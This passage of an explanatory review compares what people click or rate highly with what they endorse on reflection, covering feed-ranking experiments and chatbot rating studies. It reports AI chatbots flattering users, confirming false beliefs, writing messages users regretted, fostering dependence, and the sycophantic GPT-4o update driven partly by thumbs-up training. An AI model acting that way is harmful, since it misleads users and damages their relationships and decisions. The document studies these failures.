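| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

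All of these differences are statistically significant, though the increase in willingness to use the service again is small. People clicked less on the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but they had a higher opinion of the articles and the company.

The test was brief and somewhat artificial. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it. Of the people who received an ideal recommendation, 60% preferred a random article from the same ten. On a real platform, they might never have read the recommended article and would have missed any benefit. However, Khambatta and colleagues found similar effects among people who chose the article and people who didn't.

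Participants also gave their verdicts right after reading, so they could judge the article in hindsight but not its consequences. Nobody can tell within minutes whether personal finance tips will save them money. The payments were also hypothetical.

The two recommenders also didn't work equally well. In the training data, the articles they would have picked differed by about 15 points out of 100 in how much people ideally wanted to read them, but by only about 4 points in how much people actually wanted to read them. A large platform could probably find much more tempting articles than the ones in this experiment, so the gap in clicks might be wider in practice.

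### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. These tweets also made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness.

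Ranking by engagement therefore did no worse than the chronological list at finding tweets people said they wanted, except on politics. Its overall advantage of 0.06 is small given how much effort goes into such algorithms. The audit covers only one moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar problem after Twitter became X (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They asked 715 users about 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. The researchers attribute this to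 people often replying to posts out of anger, which the algorithm counts as a sign of interest. In terms of inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm has the wrong behavioural model for replies.

People may want to see posts that clash with their values, since some enjoy an argument and others want to know what their opponents think. The evidence that values and engagement generally conflict is also weaker than it may look. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked people's feeds by their stated values and compared the result with the original order. The average similarity was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. That suggests the original order was mostly unrelated to people's values. However, X had already selected all the posts for engagement, which leaves less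 room for the two orders to agree.

### Choices made in a hurry

People also behave differently when they have less time to think. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, and that an algorithm trained on them will learn the prejudice. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute for Economics reports that people in the paper's laboratory experiment favoured their own group more when they were rushed than when they chose at their own pace. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices also ranked movie reviews with more bias than one trained on the unhurried choices, and the bias was easier to detect in the algorithm than in the people.

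Ranking could produce that amplification. If someone chooses reviews by members of their own group 55% of the time, an algorithm that sorts reviews by the predicted chance of a click may put that group's reviews first every time.

Agan and colleagues then examined two Facebook algorithms. People scroll through News Feed fairly automatically, but they choose whom to befriend in People You May Know more deliberately. For example, the researchers found that News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know. The two products differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, so the laboratory experiment is better evidence that haste is the cause.

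More deliberate answers don't remove every bias. Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten tweets that each user had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference. The list was also drawn from only about 20 tweets per user, which may have included few civil tweets from the other side.

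The problem also arises outside social media. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give the example of an algorithm that learns from the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although its designers hope to capture the radiologists' reflective judgement.

### Experiments that change the feed

If engagement is a poor guide, a feed that relies on it less might serve people better. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension either left each person's feed unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankings. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources.

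Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent per day fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People's well-being did not improve, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers had chosen the content for its expected benefit to society, without asking each user what they wanted on reflection. The results suggest that people won't necessarily be glad to get what experts consider constructive.

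Feeds can also change the people whose clicks they learn from. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. After a few weeks, a user's clicks on political posts may partly reflect what the algorithm has shown them. Carroll and colleagues raised this problem about preferences that a system can influence.

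### When the ideal is the unreliable signal

People may say they would ideally read about pensions just because they think they ought to, while a click can reveal a want they are reluctant to admit. Suppose a man tells his friends, and half believes, that he is happy in his job, but opens every job ad in his feed. A recommender that followed his stated preferences would stop showing him job ads, even though his clicks were a better guide to what he wants.

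*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) offers some evidence that people want content few would defend. In a large experiment that partly randomised people's feeds, users shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they still saw. Those who tended to share toxic posts also shared fewer posts overall, which suggests that they found the changed feed less appealing. This looks like real demand for toxic content, although a craving would produce the same behaviour.

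Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed for an invented person, hoping they would answer more honestly if they felt less pressure to look good. Participants prioritised accuracy and diversity, and found their feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. But people may hold higher standards when choosing for someone else than when choosing for themselves. The study also left out people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common a mismatch is.

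The objection most weakens Khambatta and colleagues' main result. Someone who believes they ought to read about personal finance will probably also say that reading about it left them better off, whether or not it did. The same belief could raise the amount they say they would pay. The study still shows that people enjoyed one kind of article more and thought the other was a better use of their time, so even by their own account, a click doesn't measure everything they care about.

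Milli and colleagues' finding about political tweets holds up better. Their participants judged particular tweets instead of describing their ideals, and people anxious to look good would probably not have kept so many attacks on their political opponents. The laboratory result on rushed choices does not depend on stated ideals, because the researchers compared people's choices and varied only the time they had to make them. The objection does not affect the arithmetic of the two-system model either. The feed with cliffhangers and the feed with more variety produce equally long sessions whichever system we regard as the real person, though we do have to choose between the systems before calling either feed worse.

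People also sometimes watch what they say they want. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to state and revise their preferences as they browse, then adjusts the feed to match. In a ten-day study of 15 people, videos people said they wanted made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version, compared with 20.3% for people who had to start any changes themselves. People with the full version spent 58.7% of their viewing time on those videos, more than the videos' share of the feed. If their stated preferences had been mere aspirations, they would probably have skipped them. However, the sample was very small, and the regular prompts may have encouraged people to live up to their answers.

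Viewing time alone can be hard to interpret, as a campaign to get people to sleep shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. The platform showed the clips to a randomly chosen group of users and was more likely to show them between one and five in the morning. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

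Luo and colleagues conclude that many of these users had an unmet taste for celebrity videos. The recommender had seldom shown them any, so it had little evidence of this taste until the campaign provided some. Afterwards, it recommended more celebrity videos. They describe this as correcting the system's mistaken beliefs about what users truly prefer. In the two-system model, though, longer viewing could mean that the new videos were more worthwhile or only that they were harder to stop watching. The platform would have to ask people how long they had meant to watch to tell which was true.

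## Do people give high ratings to AI answers they later regret?

Unlike a video platform, a chatbot company can sometimes see how things turned out for a user, who may ask for advice, act on it, return to the same conversation to say how it went, and then rate the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used records from Anthropic's chatbot Claude to study how people rate conversations that could lead them astray. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

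### Looking for trouble in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They chose these three failures because each can lead people to do things they later regret. They use "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, which each person has to discover for themselves. Values in this sense are close to reflective preferences.

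A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's control over a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That power is harmless if the doctor uses it as the patient would want.

They used one Claude model to filter out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another to grade the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The conversations came from a single week in December 2025. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

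| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up facts | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to the chatbot | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

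These rates are rough. The grading model came within one level of a human's grade more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would come that close on every conversation except those the human graded "severe."

In most of these conversations, users got what they had asked for. The chatbot distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with what people already suspected, often about someone else's thoughts or feelings, and seldom by inventing facts. People asked whether they had been wrong in an argument and accepted the chatbot's answer. They also asked for the exact words to send to a partner, and some came back for the next message each time the partner replied.

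### Thumbs-up rates before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether the potential was to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

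The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had already happened. The thumbs-up rate was substantially below the baseline when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but it was still above the baseline when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

The drop for actions fits the difference between immediate and hindsight feedback. A user can rate a well-written message to an ex-partner before sending it, but a user who sends it, gets blocked and returns to complain rates it knowing the outcome. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Some said the message had not sounded like them.

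But the drop is partly due to how the category was defined. A conversation counted as an actual distortion of action only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the chatbot's influence, and people who have just done that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The result shows that people use the rating buttons to express regret when they feel it, but not how many of those who acted on the advice later regretted it, because the researchers compared different conversations and did not ask the same people to rate an answer twice.

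The cases of false belief are more revealing, because a conversation could fall in that category even if the user never regretted it. In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in things like coordinated surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some had lost money, ended relationships or exposed themselves to legal trouble, and most still held the belief. They had experienced some of the consequences, but interpreted them through the belief that had caused them. Waiting for the outcome improves a rating only if the person can recognise what went wrong.

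In the December sample, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has no particular reason to go back and say so.

### Other reasons the ratings could be high

Users choose whether to rate a conversation, so those who do may differ from those who don't. They are probably more likely to rate a conversation that went very well or very badly. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Someone in the middle of a breakup may be grateful for any sympathetic reply, and the high rating would then reflect the subject and the user's state of mind more than the distortion. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, so the subject is a less likely explanation, but people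 also differ within a subject.

The timing of the conversations is another possible cause. Between 73% and 76% of ratings were positive in the last three months of 2024, compared with 81% to 84% from April 2025 onwards. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment also became more common over the period, particularly after May 2025. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users rated Claude more highly in general, but the researchers compared them with a single baseline for the whole period. If such conversations were twice as common from May 2025 as before, timing alone would give them a thumbs-up rate of about 80.7%, nearly a percentage point above the baseline.

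A further analysis has the same weakness. Rated conversations had higher rates of disempowerment potential in months when a larger share of them was about mental health, with a correlation of 0.92. But any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated. The researchers also point out that the correlation could appear even if users disliked disempowerment in every subject, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

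The researchers draw a more modest conclusion that survives these objections. If people had noticed and disliked the potential for distortion, they should have given lower ratings, but they did not. A company that relied on thumbs-up rates to find these conversations would miss most of them.

### Testing a preference model

A high thumbs-up rate matters more if it affects training. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a *preference model*, the reward model used in RLHF, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations with a language model's help and kept the 360 most likely to prompt a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers for each conversation they kept.

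They then used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high-scoring answers. The share of disempowering answers would therefore rise with N if the preference model favoured them and fall if it penalised them, but the share hardly changed. For comparison, the researchers simulated a preference model that always chose an answer that wasn't disempowering when one was available.

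So this preference model did not favor disempowering answers, as users' ratings appeared to, but it did not correct for that tendency either. One example shows why this is hard to judge. A user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In one answer, the chatbot tells the user to stop and eat, take ten minutes away from the computer, and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139. If the scores work as in the Bradley–Terry formula, they imply that people would prefer the first answer about 73% of the time.

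The researchers count the first answer as disempowering, but many tired people would be glad of it both at lunchtime and that evening. They acknowledge that their automated grader was noisy and sometimes graded two answers with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". A preference model might reasonably ignore such phrases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

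On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT. Ratings had more influence on the training of this version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified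 the shift towards sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. The users' approval didn't reveal the problem, just as immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment barely differed between a misleading assistant and a more honest one.

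OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the following two days and decided by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped to cause the problem, but it was also among the evidence that led to this decision, after far more people had used the model for longer and for their own purposes.

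OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testers and to holding back a model for behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it was changing how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. That would address the problem directly if OpenAI can measure long-term satisfaction.

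This is the best-known case of ratings making a widely used model worse, but it does not show how much of the change the ratings caused. OpenAI wrote its explanation within days of the rollback and called it an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, and it reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. It also defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

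### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-up

*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta built chatbots with invented personalities for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. When they compared successive versions of the chatbot, both predictions mostly agreed with their main reward model, which they had trained on paid annotators' choices. But they judged both predictions unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

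Besides the flattery that surrounds a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, they found three problems:

- Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A system that learns from this will prefer long answers to clarifying questions, even when the question is what made the answer good.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. The prediction can therefore become more accurate by recognising the kind of conversation, without getting any better at judging the reply.
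- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest reply.

The first of these is a timing problem, even in a conversation of a few minutes. A clarifying question is useful because of what comes later in the conversation, so ratings of individual messages don't reflect its value.

The developers had also learned to be careful from the twelfth version of their model. One of their reward models scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. In a seven-day trial with real users, however, the share of people who engaged with the chatbot barely changed, and engagement among those who did fell by 2.9%. The training had produced replies that scored well without being more engaging. After that, the developers treated any score above 65% as a warning.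 They used predictions of thumbs-up and continuation only to help choose examples for the model to imitate, which limits how far training can exploit flaws in those predictions.

Meta aimed throughout to increase engagement. Its best versions raised the share of people engaging by up to 8.8%, and the depth of engagement by up to 19.4%, over a week. Like session length, which could not separate cliffhangers from variety, these figures do not show whether people were glad of the extra time. The objections to thumbs-up ratings are more telling because even a company that wanted only to keep people talking found the ratings too easy to exploit.

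### Experiments on flattering advice

These companies' records can't show that people rate an answer highly *because* it agrees with them. To show that, researchers have to randomly choose who gets the agreeable answer, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did for advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

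In the first experiment, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind and imagined being the person at fault. They then read an AI answer that either supported that person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals.

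| | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated the answers as high quality | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. They were less willing to make amends after using it, possibly in part because its answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

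Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In it, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the effects were the same when the AI wrote in a neutral, machine-like tone and when participants were told that the answer came from an AI.

This is strong evidence that agreement itself raises ratings, and that people give higher ratings to answers that make them less likely to apologise. A company that trained on such ratings would reward sycophancy, even if it didn't mean to. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, and those figures are more realistic.

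The two experiments in the 2025 paper do not show regret, however. Participants answered straight after reading or chatting, and they reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and no outsider judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right that they had nothing to apologise for. To find out how many regretted following the chatbot's lead, researchers would have to ask them again after they next spoke to the other person.

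### What happens over several weeks

A few trials have followed people long enough to compare their early impressions with later results. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had about 2,300 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o. Some discussed their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes, and about three quarters of this group later said they had followed the advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, this group's well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with the model.

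Following advice is stronger evidence of approval than a thumbs-up, because it takes some effort. These people acted on the advice, but it did them no measurable good. Because it did them no lasting harm, the trial gives little support to the idea that they would regret following it. A measure of general well-being may also be too coarse to detect the benefit of a good decision about, say, when to ask for a pay rise.

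Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues studied companion-like AI in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In trials with about 3,500 people, they adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. People found the relationship-seeking versions appealing at first. Over four weeks, they enjoyed these versions less but became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

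That separation between enjoying something and wanting more of it is what one would expect from a craving. It also means that the two signals Meta considered could diverge over time, with users rating their conversations as less pleasant while their chance of returning stayed high or rose. A company that tracked only whether users returned would conclude that the companion was getting better.

OpenAI and researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people. The heaviest users of ChatGPT reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse.

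### Do people want to hand over decisions?

Some of the people in Sharma and colleagues' data may be relying on AI deliberately. A user who hates writing difficult emails and lets a chatbot write all of them might endorse that arrangement however long they thought about it. The researchers accept that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer. They define deferring as a problem only if it leaves a person with false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

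Users who are content to let the AI write for them and users who will later regret it may both give a thumbs-up, so the rating does not distinguish them. The regretted messages show that some users are in the second group. Such messages are rare, but that is weak evidence that most users are content, since most people who regret a message will not report it to the chatbot that wrote it.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when a later version seemed cold. The complaints may have come from different people, or from the same people wanting warmth without flattery. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that users should be able to choose whether an assistant carries out their wishes, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. A choice made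 before a difficult conversation would be better evidence of a real wish to defer than a rating given during one, much as setting a phone lock at nine is evidence of what someone wants at eleven.

Developers have tried to make their models less sycophantic. Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy had declined from one generation of Claude to the next but had not disappeared, though it gave no figures with that statement. It also considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient, because in many of the concerning conversations the user hands over a decision and the chatbot goes along with it. For example, a chatbot could be candid about a user's faults and still write the message to the ex-partner when asked.

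## Can a system learn from reflective judgements instead?

When a chatbot writes a message to a user's ex-partner, it gives the user what they want at that moment. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user would still want it after some thought, so a developer needs different evidence. Simulated hindsight and recommendations fitted to people's ideals are two attempts to get that evidence. Researchers and companies have also tried asking people to reflect before they judge, predicting what people would conclude if they did, and giving a system written principles that refer to reflection.

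### A conversation before the judgement

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that helps a person work out what they mean by a value such as respect. The system then judges an AI agent's behaviour on that person's behalf.

1. The person watches a few varied examples of a simulated agent's behaviour and explains whether each one is respectful.
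2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. The person explains whether these matter, and can go back to the examples if their view has changed.
3. The system shows the person another example, chosen because the model is least sure how they will judge it.
4. The language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour as the person would.

For the third step, the system calculates

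uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the model puts the chances at 90% and 10%, the uncertainty is 0.2. If it puts them at 50% each, the uncertainty is 1, and the person's answer will be more useful.

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one watched a simulated farm where four agents each owned an orchard, and judged whether one of them behaved respectfully. The other nine judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to harm one group or another. After the conversation, everyone labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the system's predictions. Guessing would score about 50% in the table.

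| What the predictions used | Farm | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, explanations and the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| A simple neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| A similar network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The conversation clearly helped the language model predict people's judgements about the farm (p = 0.002). The driving study had only nine participants and provides weaker evidence (p = 0.05).

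Neither study shows that reflection improved anyone's judgement. All the participants had the conversation before labelling the cases, so the researchers could not compare these labels with ones made without reflection. The language model may have done better simply because it had more text about each person's reasons.

A conversation was not always the best use of people's time, either. The driving conversations took about 18 minutes on average. At the speed people worked, they could have labelled 30 cases in about seven minutes, and a simple network trained on those labels was far more accurate. Labels were less useful on the farm, where people had very different ideas of respect. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. A model trained on everyone's pooled labels had 21 times as much data but did no better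 than guessing. Guided reflection therefore looks most useful when people disagree and each person can judge only a few cases.

The conversation also led several participants to revise their definition of respect, after the language model suggested features they hadn't considered. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be. But different suggestions might have led the same people to a different definition, which the study did not test.

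### Predicting the slow answer from the quick one

Few users would spend a quarter of an hour reflecting on every request. Evans and Stuhlmüller, two of the researchers behind the donut-store model, had earlier looked for a less time-consuming method with several colleagues. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans et al., 2018) aimed to predict slow judgements from quick ones. For example, checking a video lecture for errors might take five hours, but a first impression takes 30 seconds, and platforms already have huge numbers of first impressions. A system given many quick judgements and a few slow ones might learn when the quick ones are reliable.

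Researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, people judged claims about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they used a search engine to check politicians' statements. Each person gave a probability within seconds that the claim was true and could revise it twice, taking up to about four minutes for a claim about a quantity and eight for a political statement.

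The researchers then tested how well algorithms could predict the final answers. For the estimates, always predicting 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138. The best algorithm reduced this to 0.098 when the training data included all the available slow judgements. When the researchers hid about 97% of the slow judgements, the best error was 0.112, so about two thirds of the improvement remained.

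People's slow judgements were more accurate than their quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so the dataset was a poor test of whether a system could predict the effects of reflection. The algorithms also struggled to learn from differences between people or between questions. One of the two best methods ignored both the content of the question and who was answering it, so it could not have predicted anyone's view of a new question. For the political statements, even the most accurate algorithm had an error of 0.123, compared with 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

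Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. They recommended tasks that need more thought, with more answers from each person. They also suggested asking about subjective matters, such as how useful a research paper is to the reader.

The research organisation Ought, which collaborated on the project, later discontinued the app that collected the data. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to a broader plan to train fast AI systems to predict the judgements of people who have more and more help with their thinking. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans describes the aim as an agent that takes whichever action would get the most approval after slow judgement.

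Today's language models interpret such questions far better than the algorithms of 2018 did, which removes one obstacle. But a system still needs some slow judgements to learn from. Suppose someone rates a late evening on their phone three points lower at breakfast than they did that night. If the drop is about the same every time, a few dozen breakfast ratings would be enough for a system to learn to subtract three points. If the drop depends on what they watched and what they had to do the next day, the system would need many more. For a mortgage, a single fully informed rating could take decades to get.

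The cost of paying people to reflect may be less of a problem for a large company. If contractors had needed a 16-minute conversation, the average on Blair and colleagues' farm, for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts whose responses they ranked for InstructGPT, the conversations would have taken 8,800 hours, or 220 hours for each of 40 contractors. The harder problem is that the company would be collecting the contractors' reflective judgements instead of the users'. If users differ as much as people did about respect, the contractors' judgements could be a poor guide to what a particular user would want.

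### Principles that refer to reflection

A developer can also ask a model to work out what a user would want on reflection. Anthropic does this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave and which it uses to train them. According to the constitution, Claude should not encourage people to rely on it in ways that are against their genuine interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind a person would endorse on reflection.

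The constitution applies this to someone who asks for a piece of code. They may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares whether they have other good sources of support.

What users would endorse on reflection is a better standard than a thumbs-up when they ask a chatbot to write all their difficult messages. It allows for people who want to hand the job over, and it requires no extra ratings. However, Claude has to guess what each person would endorse, often from a single conversation.

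Under the constitution, Claude should also consider users' long-term flourishing, which can conflict with what they would endorse. The woman who gave up her job to care for her father would endorse her decision on reflection, though she lost her health and savings because of it. Anthropic treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, which is a reason for Claude to help her with her plan. Claude still has to judge which consideration matters more, and a general principle can't settle every such case in advance.

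### Showing an AI what you want, or telling it

A user could make the guessing easier by writing down what they want, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) suggests that people may find that difficult. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Afterwards they made 13 similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the AI. For each person, the researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions.

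| What the AI received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's first 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions is small, less than half a question out of 13, but statistically significant (p < 0.001). Just two choices worked as well as the instructions, as long as they came from the more difficult pairs. The AI-written descriptions did about as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but people found this hard to do. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's descriptions.

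This is only weak evidence against asking people what they want, because the researchers scored the AI against more choices of the same kind, made soon afterwards in similar conditions. An AI that copied someone's habits would do well on such a test whether or not the person approved of those habits. In the scrolling example, a record showing that someone scrolled on 80% of nights would predict next week's behaviour better than the note "get me to bed by eleven", even though the note could be a better guide to what the person wants.

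The lotteries also gave people little reason to act on impulse and regret it, unlike a phone at bedtime. Participants could see the average payment from each lottery and how much the payments varied. Ellis and Huang leave it to later research to study present bias and people's desire to give respectable answers. Their result shows that choices communicate preferences well when they are a fair guide to what people want.

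Some participants made choices that they might have changed on reflection. For example, a person may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, the person's preference should stay the same, because the second pair only divides both chances by four. Each inconsistency of this general kind reduced the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points and from choices by 2.6. Choices therefore had the greatest advantage over instructions for the least consistent people. But Slovic and Tversky found that some people change their minds about such gambles after hearing an argument, and an AI that copied their original choices would repeat a pattern that they had rejected.

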